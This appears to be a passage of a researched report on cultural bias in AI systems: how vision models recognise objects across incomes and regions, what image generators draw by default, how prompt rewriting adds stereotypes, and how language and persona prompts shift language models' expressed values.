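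Researchers could test where cultural norms come from by using two base models whose pretraining corpora differ mainly in how much text they contain about Nigerian families. They would fine-tune both on the same answers advising an eldest child to stay near ageing parents, then ask a question the answers didn't cover, such as whether to pay a cousin's school fees. If post-training selects among values learned in pretraining, the model trained on more text about Nigerian families should be more likely to advise helping the cousin. If post-training instils the value by itself, both models should give much the same advice.

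## Do vision models recognise some cultures better than others?

Researchers have also varied the training data of vision models. They usually test whether a model can name what is in a photograph, so the results mostly concern cultural knowledge and only occasionally values.

### How a model learns from captions

A contrastive vision-language model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a list of the same length. The lists are scaled so that their dot product equals their cosine similarity.

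The training program takes a batch of captioned pictures and compares every picture with every caption in it. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, give the loss for SigLIP, a widely used family of these models from Google. Rearranged slightly, it is

L = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(1 + exp(−zᵢⱼ sᵢⱼ)), with sᵢⱼ = t xᵢ·yⱼ − b

Here n is the number of pairs in the batch, xᵢ is the list for picture i, and yⱼ is the list for caption j. The label z is 1 if the picture and caption belong together and −1 if they don't. The training program adjusts t and b along with the encoders. The loss is small when the score s is high for matching pairs and low for mismatched ones. OpenAI's CLIP uses a different loss based on the same principle.

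Suppose a batch contains photographs of an owambe (the Yoruba party described earlier), a child's birthday party in Ohio and a parked car, captioned "owambe", "birthday party" and "car". If the image encoder gives both party photographs the same numbers, the caption "owambe" has the same score s with each, though it belongs to only one. Those two comparisons add log(1 + e⁻ˢ) + log(1 + eˢ) to the loss, and this sum is always at least 2 log 2, or about 1.39. The same is true of "birthday party", so the four comparisons add at least 2.77 before the division by n. If the encoder learns to tell the parties apart, perhaps by the women's headties, the sum of these four terms can fall almost to zero.

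Now suppose both parties have the caption "party". The text encoder gives identical captions identical numbers, so each photograph scores the same with either caption. The four comparisons then add at least 2.77, however well the image encoder separates the two photographs.

| Captions of the two parties | Lowest cost if the photographs get the same numbers | Lowest cost if they get different numbers |
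|---|---|---|
| "owambe" and "birthday party" | 2.77 | Near 0 |
| "party" and "party" | 2.77 | 2.77 |

Real batches contain 16,000 pairs or more, but captions still determine which visual differences help lower the loss. If a filter keeps only English captions, the model never trains on a photograph with a Yoruba caption.

A trained model names an object by comparing the numbers that represent the picture with those that represent each possible label, then picking the closest label. Researchers call this zero-shot classification if the model had no extra training on those labels. If nearly every training picture captioned "stove" showed a gas or electric cooker, a picture of a clay hearth may match "fireplace" more closely than "stove".

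### Soap, spices and household income

The best-known evidence of unequal recognition is older than CLIP. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested five commercial recognition services and one model trained on public data. The test images came from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items that records each family's country and income. The version used covered 264 homes in 54 countries. People judged whether any of a system's five best guesses was right.

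Six vision systems were on average about 10 percentage points less accurate on items from homes with price-adjusted incomes below $50 a month than on items from homes with incomes above $3,500. They were about 15 points less accurate on items photographed in Somalia or Burkina Faso than on those photographed in the United States. All six labelled soap in a Nepalese home as food, while several gave labels for bathroom items, such as a sink, when shown soap in a British home.

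DeVries and colleagues suggest two causes. The main image collections contained few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, and their builders had usually found pictures by searching in English. When the researchers searched the photo site Flickr for the same things in English and Hindi, the results looked clearly different. This fits the idea that the training data caused the gap, but the researchers did not test it by training models on other data.

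Some of the gap comes from the labels in the test. A Dollar Street photograph labelled "refrigerator" may show pots that a poorer family uses to keep things cool. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) describes a straw mat labelled "bed" and adds separate labels for the object and its function. Without these, a model that correctly identifies the mat may be marked wrong.

*Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) had annotators record how about 14,000 of the photographs differed from typical pictures of the same object, using a list of 16 factors. It defined typical pictures as those that a standard recognition model had classified correctly with the most confidence, so the choice of typical pictures depended partly on what that model had learned.

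### How newer models score

*GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is a more recent test with simpler labels. It contains 61,940 crowdsourced photographs of 40 kinds of object from six world regions. Researchers also use a set of 1,542 photographs of 884 landmarks in 84 countries, taken from the Google Landmarks Dataset.

*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports zero-shot accuracy on all three tests. The table lists models of the same size and image resolution, followed by the largest SigLIP 2 model.

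| Model | Dollar Street | GeoDE | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, 303 million parameters | 52.1% | 93.6% | 56.7% |
| SigLIP 2, 303 million | 55.2% | 94.9% | 64.5% |
| SigLIP, 400 million | 56.3% | 94.9% | 71.7% |
| SigLIP 2, 400 million | 56.6% | 95.2% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP 2, 1 billion | 57.2% | 95.7% | 72.2% |

SigLIP 2 took a tenth of its training pairs from non-English pages, whereas the original SigLIP used English captions. SigLIP 2 mostly scores higher, but its 400-million-parameter version is worse at recognising landmarks than its predecessor. The developers also changed the training method, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the extra languages.

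Unfamiliar homes only partly explain the low scores on Dollar Street. Researchers match 96 of its topics to labels from ImageNet, the hand-labelled collection described earlier. Some of these labels overlap, so a reasonable answer can count as an error.

But overlapping labels cannot easily explain why accuracy rises so steeply with income. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) breaks down accuracy by income for models like SigLIP. The largest model, trained on the most data, correctly named 34.1% of items from homes with incomes below $200 a month and 66.1% from homes with incomes above $1,998. On GeoDE, the same model's accuracy ranged only from 93.6% for Africa to 96.3% for Europe.

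*DataComp* (2023) also found a smaller gap between groups on GeoDE than on Dollar Street, and notes that Dollar Street includes homes without internet access. GeoDE is crowdsourced, and its contributors presumably have a camera and an internet connection, so it may miss the poorest homes in each region. Poverty and region overlap, but these results suggest that much of the apparent Western bias is a bias towards well-off households. Dollar Street is therefore an imperfect test of culture, since a family that cooks over an open fire may be unable to afford a stove.

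### English-only and global training data

Pouget and colleagues tested the effect of training data by training models on different selections from WebLI, Google's private collection of captioned web images. The first selection contained only image-caption pairs in English. The second contained pairs in all languages, with little filtering. The third contained the same images as the second, but with every non-English caption machine-translated into English. They trained three small models on each selection, and each model processed 10 billion pairs.

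| Test | English only | Global | Global, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Guessing the country of a GeoDE photograph | 16.4% | 26.3% | 26.2% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

The English-only models did best on ImageNet, the standard test, and worst on every other test. One labelled Tehran's Milad Tower as the CN Tower in Toronto, and São Paulo's cathedral as a basilica in Montreal. On Dollar Street, training on translated global data improved accuracy in South America and Africa but lowered it in North America and Europe. It also narrowed the accuracy gap between the richest and poorest homes from 32.5 to 27.4 points.

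For household objects, global data made little difference until the researchers translated the captions. Models trained on global data with untranslated captions scored only 0.3 points higher than the English-only models on Dollar Street and 0.2 points higher on GeoDE, which is within the margin of error. The test labels were in English, so a model that had learned to connect a picture of a cooking pot with a Hindi word might still fail to connect it with "pot".

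The country-guessing test avoids this problem because it doesn't use the text encoder. The researchers trained a simple classifier to identify the country from the image encoder's output, with ten example photographs per country. Both kinds of global model scored about ten points higher than the English-only models. The global models' image encoders, whatever the language of their captions, had therefore learned differences between places that the English-only encoders had missed.

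*Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) isolates the text encoder's effect by keeping the image encoder fixed and varying only the language of the text. It used 11 concepts, 210 images and 13 languages. For each language, it compared the part of the image that best matched a concept with the part that matched it in English. The overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was lower for Arabic, Basque and Luxembourgish than for languages with more training text, by 0.114 in a smaller model and 0.143 in a larger one. Because the image encoder did not change, the difference must come from the text encoder. The English match could itself be wrong, so the test measures agreement with English rather than accuracy.

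A test in many languages may still cover few cultures. Pouget and colleagues also used Crossmodal-3600, a set of 3,600 images with captions in 36 languages, and found no significant difference between the three kinds of model when the captions were in English or translated into it. Most of the pictures from non-Western countries looked like tourist photographs, and 12 of the 100 from the Arab world showed cars.

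### Does the order of training matter?

Pouget and colleagues also trained models on one selection and then switched to another. The table compares some of these models with ones trained on a single selection or on a mixture throughout. "Global" here means the translated version.

| Training data | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8% | 70.4% |
| Five-sixths global, then one-sixth English | 45.9% | 70.3% |
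| Five-sixths English, then one-sixth global | 46.2% | 68.5% |
| Mixture of five parts English to one part global | 46.4% | 70.3% |
| Global only | 49.5% | 68.2% |

Switching a model trained on global data to English data for the last sixth of training raised its ImageNet score to that of the English-only model, but removed most of its advantage on landmarks, leaving about two points. The reverse order produced a similar landmark score but a lower ImageNet score, so a developer who cared about both tests would do better to start with global data.

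Late training therefore has a large effect on vision models, as it does on language models, but does not erase everything the model learned earlier. Here both stages used the same kind of training, so the effect must come from the order of the data, not a change of method. The mixture did about as well as the best ordering, but a developer who already has a global model can train it further on English for less than a twelfth of the cost of training a new model on a mixture.

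Pouget and colleagues describe cultural diversity and standard test scores as usually competing, but that may be partly because their models were small. Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly trained models on worldwide data in *Meta CLIP 2*. Their slides report that adding non-English image-text pairs lowered English performance for models up to the size of ViT-L/14, but not for the larger ViT-H/14. Their dataset had 5 billion pairs, about 2 billion in English. If this holds more widely, a developer with a large enough model would not have to choose between English and global data.

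### What a hundred billion examples add

A dataset can include more of the world's images by keeping every language or by collecting far more images. Wang and colleagues collected 100 billion image-text pairs with no filter for language or quality, then drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion. In the main comparison, every model processed 100 billion examples in total, but the number of distinct images varied. A model trained on the 10-billion subset, for example, went through it ten times.

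Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs made no significant difference on standard Western tests. It led to a statistically significant but uneven improvement on tests of cultural diversity. In the largest model, accuracy at guessing the country of a Dollar Street photograph rose from 40.9% to 46.3%, but accuracy at naming the object in it rose only from 51.4% to 52.6%. Landmark recognition rose from 59.9% to 61.2%, and accuracy on GeoDE hardly changed.

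The extra data therefore mainly helped the models recognise where a picture came from. This could help a model identify a local festival, but a model can also predict the country from road signs or vegetation without having learned anything about local customs.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more data reduces differences in performance between groups. Their GeoDE results mostly support this, but their Dollar Street results do not. On Dollar Street, the income gap fell slightly in two of the three model sizes (from 33.0 to 32.1 points in the largest) and rose in the middle one (from 29.8 to 30.4). If few people post photographs of poor homes online, a random sample ten times as large will contain the same small proportion of those photographs.

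The researchers also raised the share of seven languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Maori, from a combined 0.8% of the data to 1% each. This clearly improved image-caption matching in those languages and slightly lowered scores in others. Developers who want to improve recognition in a particular language would probably spend much less by changing the mixture than by collecting another 90 billion images.

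### What quality filtering removes

Wang and colleagues measured how filtering out poorly matched captions affects recognition by training models on three sets of 5 billion image-caption pairs. They sampled one at random from the English data, selected another using CLIP scores, and selected the third using a classifier they had trained on their own web data. The table shows the results after 30 billion training examples.

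| Test | Random English | CLIP filter | Other classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7% | 76.1% | 73.6% |
| Dollar Street | 50.6% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| GeoDE | 93.8% | 92.8% | 92.5% |
| Landmarks | 55.8% | 53.6% | 29.8% |
| Guessing the country of a GeoDE photograph | 31.2% | 21.8% | 13.2% |

The CLIP filter slightly improved the standard score and lowered all the others. The other classifier was much worse for landmarks and country-guessing, but it improved accuracy on Dollar Street. This may be because it kept plain pictures of ordinary objects and discarded those captioned with place names, though the researchers did not test this.

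Wang and colleagues are largely right to conclude that filtering harms cultural diversity, but the Dollar Street result shows that the effect depends on the filter and on what the test measures. A developer who tested only household objects would have preferred the classifier, even though it nearly halved accuracy on landmarks.

### Answering questions about images

Many assistants that answer questions about photographs combine an image encoder with a language model. Better recognition in the encoder could improve the answers, but the language model might also compensate for a weak encoder or fail to use a good one.

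Wang and colleagues tested this by connecting their encoders to PaliGemma, a Google model that answers questions about images. In one of the tests, MaRVL, the model judges whether a statement about a pair of images is true. Native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish chose the test's concepts and images. After further training for the task, the models scored between 76.2% and 77.0%, whether their encoders had learned from 1 billion, 10 billion or 100 billion image-text pairs. The gains from more varied data therefore did not appear on this test. But the further training could have masked differences between the encoders, and a true-or-false question about two pictures is weak evidence of whether a model can explain a custom.

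### Recognising an object and judging it

Dollar Street, GeoDE and the landmark test measure only recognition, such as whether a model mistakes a straw bed mat for a carpet. They do not measure associations, such as whether the model gives the mat numbers close to those for "dirty", or values, such as whether it tells a user that nobody should have to sleep on a mat. A low score on these tests therefore does not show that a model rates poor or non-Western homes as worse.

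Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for associations in two models trained on ImageNet pictures without labels or captions. iGPT learned to predict the next pixel, and SimCLRv2 learned to give similar numbers to altered versions of the same picture. *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (2022) points out that class labels cannot explain associations in models like these, because the models were trained without them.

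Steed and Caliskan adapted the word-embedding test described earlier. They replaced pleasant and unpleasant words with pictures, such as a sunset and a morgue. If a is a picture's association with pleasantness, calculated in the same way as for words, the effect size for two groups of pictures, X and Y, is

d = (average a in X − average a in Y) / standard deviation of a across both groups

A positive d means that group X is closer to the pleasant pictures.

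| Group X compared with group Y | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 0.34 | 1.69 |
| Other people and Arab-Muslims | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| Lighter-skinned and darker-skinned faces | 1.26 | −0.19 (not significant) |
| European Americans and African Americans | −0.62 (not significant) | −0.57 (not significant) |

Both models also associated white people with tools and Black people with weapons, and men with careers and women with family. Eight of the 15 biases tested appeared in at least one model. The other seven, including a stronger association of Asian Americans than European Americans with pictures of foreign things, did not reach significance. Steed and Caliskan attribute these null results to small samples, since several tests used fewer than ten pictures per group.

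The small samples also make the positive results less certain. The researchers accepted results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance, so some could be false. Brightness could also explain part of the skin-tone result if the pleasant pictures were lighter overall. SimCLRv2 was trained on colour-distorted copies of pictures, which should make it less sensitive to brightness, and it showed no significant skin-tone effect.

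This is still good evidence that a model can learn social associations from pictures alone. But the tests used American social categories, and they measured closeness to images such as a sunset, not opinions about how people should live. They do not show whether a model favours one culture's weddings, homes or family arrangements over another's.

More recent work suggests that a model's gender associations can change while its gaps in recognition stay almost the same. When Wang and colleagues had models label random ImageNet pictures "male" or "female", they chose "male" about 85% of the time, and increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs did not reduce this preference. SigLIP 2's developers filtered their data to reduce such associations. In the 303-million-parameter model, the preference for "male" fell from 85.5% to 57.3%, but the gap in recognition between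 rich and poor homes narrowed only from 32.0 to 31.1 points.

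## Which cultures do image generators draw by default?

An image generator has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves open, which makes its cultural default easy to see. A picture of a wedding, for example, has to show clothes, faces and a place, while a sentence can mention the wedding without describing any of them.

### From a prompt to a picture

Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator from 2022, learned from captioned pictures on the web. The training program adds random noise to a picture, and a neural network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To draw a picture, the software starts with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step until a picture that fits the prompt appears. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. Some newer generators work differently, but they also learn from captioned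 pictures.

Culture can enter an image generator at several points, including the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers. Early versions of Stable Diffusion used the text encoder from CLIP, a contrastive model. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes research by Wolfe and Caliskan, who found that CLIP tended to label white and male faces simply as "person" and to include race or gender in its labels for other faces. A generator that uses this encoder may inherit the association.

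The choice of image-caption pairs also affects what generators draw by default. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 learned only from the pairs in LAION-5B with English captions. Developers then tune generators on pictures that software rates as attractive, and those ratings depend on somebody's taste. Many commercial products also have a language model rewrite the user's prompt before the image model receives it. "A living room" might become a paragraph about a sofa, a rug and the afternoon light. Users usually can't switch this off, and often don't know it happens.

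### Whose surroundings the early generators drew

In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) asked 540 people in 27 countries to rate how well generated pictures of ten ordinary things, such as a house, a kitchen and a wedding, reflected their own surroundings. Each person rated 80 pictures from Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (to a great extent). Half the pictures came from prompts that named the person's country, and half from prompts that named no country.

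| Raters' country | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 |
| United Kingdom | 2.65 | 3.82 |
| Finland | 2.03 | 3.62 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 |
| Average of 27 countries | 2.39 | 3.49 |

"Western" is a poor description of this default, because Indians recognised their surroundings in the images far more often than Finns or Greeks did. Finland was nevertheless the closest country to GPT-4o on the values map, so a country can be close to a language model's expressed values even when an image generator's default scenes don't resemble it.

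Scores were higher in countries with larger populations (a correlation of 0.64) but were unrelated to income per person. India and the United States are by far the most populous countries in the sample, so they may account for much of that correlation. South Africa was the only African country with enough responses to include, so the study does not show how a typical Nigerian would have rated the pictures.

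In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) had Stable Diffusion draw household objects 100 times each from a plain prompt, then from prompts that added "in North America", "in Asia" or "in Africa". They used CLIP's image encoder, rather than human raters, to find which continent's images each plain-prompt image most resembled. Every backyard, 99% of front doors and 96% of kitchens most resembled the North American images.

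These figures probably overstate how American the pictures were. The comparison included only three continents, so a French kitchen would most likely have counted as North American. The pictures for Africa were stereotypes of poverty, so an ordinary middle-class kitchen in Lagos might also have been closer to the North American ones.

The stereotypes were hard to remove by changing the prompt. Stable Diffusion gave an American man a shiny new car and an Ethiopian man a broken one. When Bianchi and colleagues asked for an African man and his mansion, it still drew a simple or damaged house. A Google image search found a photograph of an African man in front of an ornate house, so the web contains such pictures, but the model had evidently learned to link Africa much more strongly with poverty than with wealth.

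*Beyond Aesthetics* (Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) tested how accurately image generators draw particular dishes, landmarks, clothes and art forms, using 1,000 prompts covering eight countries. Raters from each country scored how well the pictures matched the real thing, from 1 to 5. Google's Imagen 2 scored 4.0 for French landmarks and 2.4 for Nigerian ones, and 3.4 for American dishes and 1.9 for Brazilian ones. The researchers conclude that the models did worse on the Global South. Japan doesn't fit this pattern well, since its landmarks scored 2.2, below Nigeria's. Some of these gaps may reflect stricter judges, because each country had its own raters.

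Kannen and colleagues also measured variety, using prompts that named only a general concept such as landmarks. They counted the "effective number" of countries in each set of eight pictures, which is eight if every picture shows a different country and close to one if a single country dominates. Their figures imply about four countries per set of landmarks for Imagen 2 but only 1.4 continents, so most of the landmarks in a set came from the same continent. The paper's headline score for countries in these landmark pictures looks much worse, at 0.12 out of 1, because it multiplies variety by an automatic rating of picture quality. That rating averaged about 0.25, so even a set showing eight different countries would have scored only about 0.25.

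### What current generators draw

Newer generators follow prompts much better but still have strong defaults. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked for a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom at an outdoor ceremony. OpenAI's GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana 2, Alibaba's Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3 all drew a white couple. As with language models, image generators from Chinese developers do not always default to Chinese culture.

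Dai and colleagues also tested whether users can override such defaults. For each of 1,831 scenes, they wrote one prompt that left an attribute open, one that asked for the stereotype and one that asked for its opposite. Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52% of the pictures from open prompts and the opposite in 5%. In scenes where all three pictures from the open prompt showed the stereotype, the model followed requests for the stereotype 97% of the time and requests for the opposite 54% of the time. It drew a man when the prompt asked for "a woman mover".

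The 52% covers only scenes in which Qwen-Image had already leaned towards the stereotype, which the researchers selected from 4,705 candidates, so it is not a rate for ordinary prompts. The stereotypes came from two collections written by American crowdworkers and mostly concern jobs, race and gender. For nationality, the software that judged the pictures could rarely identify which group a picture showed.

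A picture's format can strengthen a stereotype. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) found that Nano Banana 2's bias score was 27.5 percentage points higher for comics than for single photographs. Two older open models scored near zero, but largely because they followed the instructions poorly.

Image generators also draw some countries as richer than others. In *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) used four open models to generate 160,000 pictures of ten things, including houses, cars and stoves, in 16 named countries. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated each picture's wealth and state of repair. The pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia were rated poorest and most worn, and those of the United States, Britain and Japan richest. A dirt or gravel road appeared in the background of 77% of the Nigerian car pictures, while 85% of the American ones had a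 paved road.

Some of this gap is real, since Nigeria has more unpaved roads than the United States. A stronger sign of distortion is how little the pictures varied within each country. The researchers measured variety for each question, such as what a house is made of, with

diversity = (e^H − 1) / (K − 1), where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here K is the number of possible answers and pᵢ is the share of pictures that show answer i. The score is 0 if every picture shows the same answer and 1 if all answers are equally common. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew 99% of Egyptian houses as stone, so its score for that question is near 0. None of the four models showed a wide range of wealth in any country. FLUX.1's pictures looked the wealthiest and best kept but scored low on visual variety, so *GeoDiv* suggests a trade-off between polish and diversity. Tuning for attractive pictures could explain such a trade-off,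 but the study did not compare models before and after that tuning.

An image generator may also contain cultural information that doesn't appear in its pictures by default. *Where Culture Fades* (2025) found that prompts in various languages often produced culturally neutral or English-looking pictures. In two models, the researchers traced cultural information to a small set of artificial neurons in a few layers. Amplifying those neurons made the pictures fit the culture better without retraining, so the models already contained at least some of the missing information.

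### Do generators exaggerate their training data?

If a quarter of the engineers in a training set are women but only a tenth of those in the generated pictures are, the generator seems to have made the skew worse. Researchers call this bias amplification. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested it on Stable Diffusion, whose training pictures are public. For each of 62 occupations they calculated

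amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures. For the engineers, this gives 40 − 25 = 15 points.

The result depends on which training pictures are compared with the generated ones. The prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", never mentioned gender, but about 60% of the training captions did. Caption writers mention gender more often when it is unexpected. They mentioned it for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones. Many of the women in the training set therefore had captions such as "female mechanic", which taught the model more about what to draw for that phrase than for "mechanic". Among engineers whose captions did not mention gender, only about 10% were women, the same share as in the generated pictures.

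Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions that were progressively more like the prompts. These are the averages for version 1.4:

| Comparison | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Most similar captions, without gender words | 4.35 |
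| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure makes the model look better than it should, because many of those captions specified a gender. For captions without gender words, the figure was 2.05. Most of the apparent exaggeration came from the mismatch between captions and prompts, though a small part remained unexplained.

A fair comparison between generated images and training images needs training captions that are about as detailed as the prompts and use words in the same sense. "President" in a caption often meant the head of a company or a club, while Stable Diffusion usually drew a head of state. The comparison also needs several prompts, since "a portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men and "a photo of an attorney at work" mostly women. Finally, it needs access to the training images, so it isn't possible for most commercial generators.

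The study covered gender, but the same problem could arise with culture. Suppose a training set has 1,000 wedding photographs, half of them American, and captions name the country for 10% of the American weddings and 60% of the others. That leaves 450 American and 200 other photographs captioned simply "wedding". A generator that copied its data perfectly would draw an American wedding 69% of the time when asked for "a wedding". A researcher who compared this with the 50% in the whole set would wrongly conclude that the model had exaggerated the American share. Users who type "a wedding" would still get an American one 69% of the time, whatever the cause. Adding photographs of Yoruba weddings would do little to change this if every caption called them Yoruba.

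### When the product rewrites the prompt

Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, examined how products rewrite prompts before passing them to the image model. They sent 280 everyday prompts to OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5 and to Google's Imagen 4, first in English with no country named, then with a country named and in one of its languages. Measured by cosine similarity, the rewritten prompts for the United States were closest to those with no country, followed by those for Britain. Prompting in English helped both countries, but Germany ranked third with prompts in German, ahead of Australia with prompts in English, so language does not explain the whole order.

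For many other countries, the rewriting added the same few details whatever the subject. Finland got snow and birch trees even in prompts about advertising or politics. Egypt got pyramids and Mexico got sombreros. In the Swiss and Nordic versions, at least one of a country's ten most distinctive added words appeared in 77% to 96% of prompts. Rewriting can therefore stereotype rich European countries as heavily as poorer ones, though with more flattering images, such as chalets instead of broken cars.

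To test whether GPT-Image-1.5's prompt rewriting changed the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave the original and rewritten prompts to two open image models that don't rewrite prompts. With the rewritten prompts, Australian scenes gained kangaroos and the outback, and British ones gained pubs and cobblestones. Because each comparison used the same image model, the rewriting must have caused these additions. India was a partial exception, since the image models drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts too. The main test covered only four English-speaking countries, though a smaller test on Switzerland gave similar results.

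The rewriter is a language model, so its stereotypes may come from its web training data. But the developer decides whether to use a rewriter and what instructions to give it, and can change either without retraining the image model.

Developers have also used this kind of control to correct a skew. Bianchi and colleagues found that OpenAI's safeguards gave DALL-E's pictures of occupations a range of skin tones, but DALL-E still drew shabbier houses beside African men than beside American men. Google overcorrected. In February 2024 it stopped its Gemini assistant from generating pictures of people after users shared results that included Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google said it had tuned the product to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong. It did not describe the mechanism in detail, but users' reports suggested that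 the product was adding ethnic descriptions to their prompts.

Photographs of German soldiers from the 1940s overwhelmingly show white men, so the training pictures are an unlikely source of this error. A product decision had overridden the default from the data in a case where that default was accurate. Pictures from a finished product are therefore weak evidence about its training data, whether they look too Western or too diverse.

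A blanket instruction to vary people's ethnicity applies to a historical army as much as to a wedding. Dai and colleagues' results suggest that more specific corrections are hard to automate. A combined score for low bias and fidelity to the prompt rose by up to 9.5 points when they told the correction software which stereotype a prompt was likely to evoke, but by at most 2.9 points when the software had to find the stereotype in a database.

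In *Back to the Communities* (2025), some participants accepted that an ambiguous prompt needs a default but objected to its always being Western. They suggested that generators offer pictures from several cultural settings instead of one, so a user who asks for a wedding could choose between a white dress, a red sari and an owambe.

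## Do more languages or a named country change the answers?

If a model takes on the values in its training text, it should express different values in different languages. Danes write most Danish text, for example, so a question in Danish should then bring out at least some Danish values. But models also learn about each culture from text in other languages, which could blur the differences.

### Changing only the language

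Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this prediction in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Danish and Dutch are each spoken mainly in one country, so they reasoned that answers in these languages should match local values if a model's values come from pretraining, and American values if they come from post-training, which developers do mostly in English.

Researchers prompted three of Google's Gemma models and three older OpenAI models to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic. The prompt didn't name a country. Another model judged how many of the imagined people were in favour. The researchers then checked whether the topics with the most support in the models' answers also had the most support in real surveys.

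In Dutch, five of the six models matched Americans better than they matched the Dutch. In Danish, three matched Americans better than they matched Danes, and in Portuguese, none matched Americans better than Portuguese speakers. Neither explanation fits all of these results. The test also distinguishes between the two explanations less clearly than the researchers intended, because a model that learned mostly from English web pages could give American answers in Dutch before any post-training.

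The models' answers also varied more across different prompts on the same topic than real respondents' answers did across repeated samples. The highest correlation with a human population was only about 0.4. A model's consistency was a better predictor of how closely its answers matched people's than its skill in the language was. Gemma models with better language skills matched people more closely in all four languages, but OpenAI models with better Dutch matched them less closely in Dutch.

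Rigouts Terryn and Bulté separated the effect of language from that of naming a culture. They paired each of 11 languages with one country, such as Hindi with India. They asked ten models to reply in each language "from the perspective of a human", in each language from the perspective of a person from the paired country, and in English from that person's perspective. The table shows, as average correlations, how well differences between the models' answers for the 11 countries matched differences between those countries' people.

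| Prompt | Hofstede's survey | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, no culture named | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, culture named | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, culture named | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Changing the language changed the answers about as much as naming a culture did, but most of the changes had little to do with how people's views differ between countries. For example, people's views on whether homosexuality is justifiable varied widely between countries, with a standard deviation of 0.59 times the mean. When only the language changed, the standard deviation of the models' answers was 0.10 times the mean, because they gave tolerant answers in nearly every language.

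Some of the agreement may come from differences in translation. When only the language changed, the question with the highest correlation (0.62) was whether casual sex is justifiable. The German version of the survey asks about sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version asks about sex outside marriage. A model could answer these questions differently without having German or Arab values.

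The models leaned so strongly towards Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Japan that their answers to World Values Survey questions in Hindi correlated at 0.25 with Indians' answers and 0.70 with Americans'. Asking in English for an Indian perspective slightly lowered the correlation with Indians' answers, to 0.20, and slightly raised the correlation with Americans', to 0.72. The models' answers were less like Russians' when the questions were in Russian than they were, on average, when the questions were in the other languages.

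The main exception was an English prompt that asked for an Arab perspective. It reduced the correlation with all four favoured countries below 0.5, but the answers resembled those of Iranians (0.67) more than those of Egyptians (0.48). Interviewers did not ask Egyptians four of the questions, so the two figures are not fully comparable. Some replies were caricatures. Gemini, answering as a Dutch person, wrote that it dreamed of leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields, and Llama began several Russian answers with "Comrade".

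These results seem to conflict with the evidence on Chinese state media, where asking models in Chinese made their answers more favourable to China's government. But ordinary writing about family and morality is much less uniform than state media, so a language may be a weaker cue to what its speakers think about these subjects.

### Telling the model who is answering

A prompt can mention a country to describe the user ("I am from Jordan"), to give the model a part to play ("Answer as if you are from Jordan"), or to request a prediction ("How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?"). In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared these prompts with simply asking in the local language. They gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in 13 combinations of country and language, including Arabic in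 Jordan and English in Kenya.

They measured each prompt's effect with

improvement = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

B is the model's answer to the question in English with no country named, R is its answer to the new prompt, and H is the spread of answers among real people. The distance d runs from 0 to 1. The result is positive if the new prompt moved the model towards the population and negative if it moved the model away.

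| Model | Local language only | User's country | Playing a part | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
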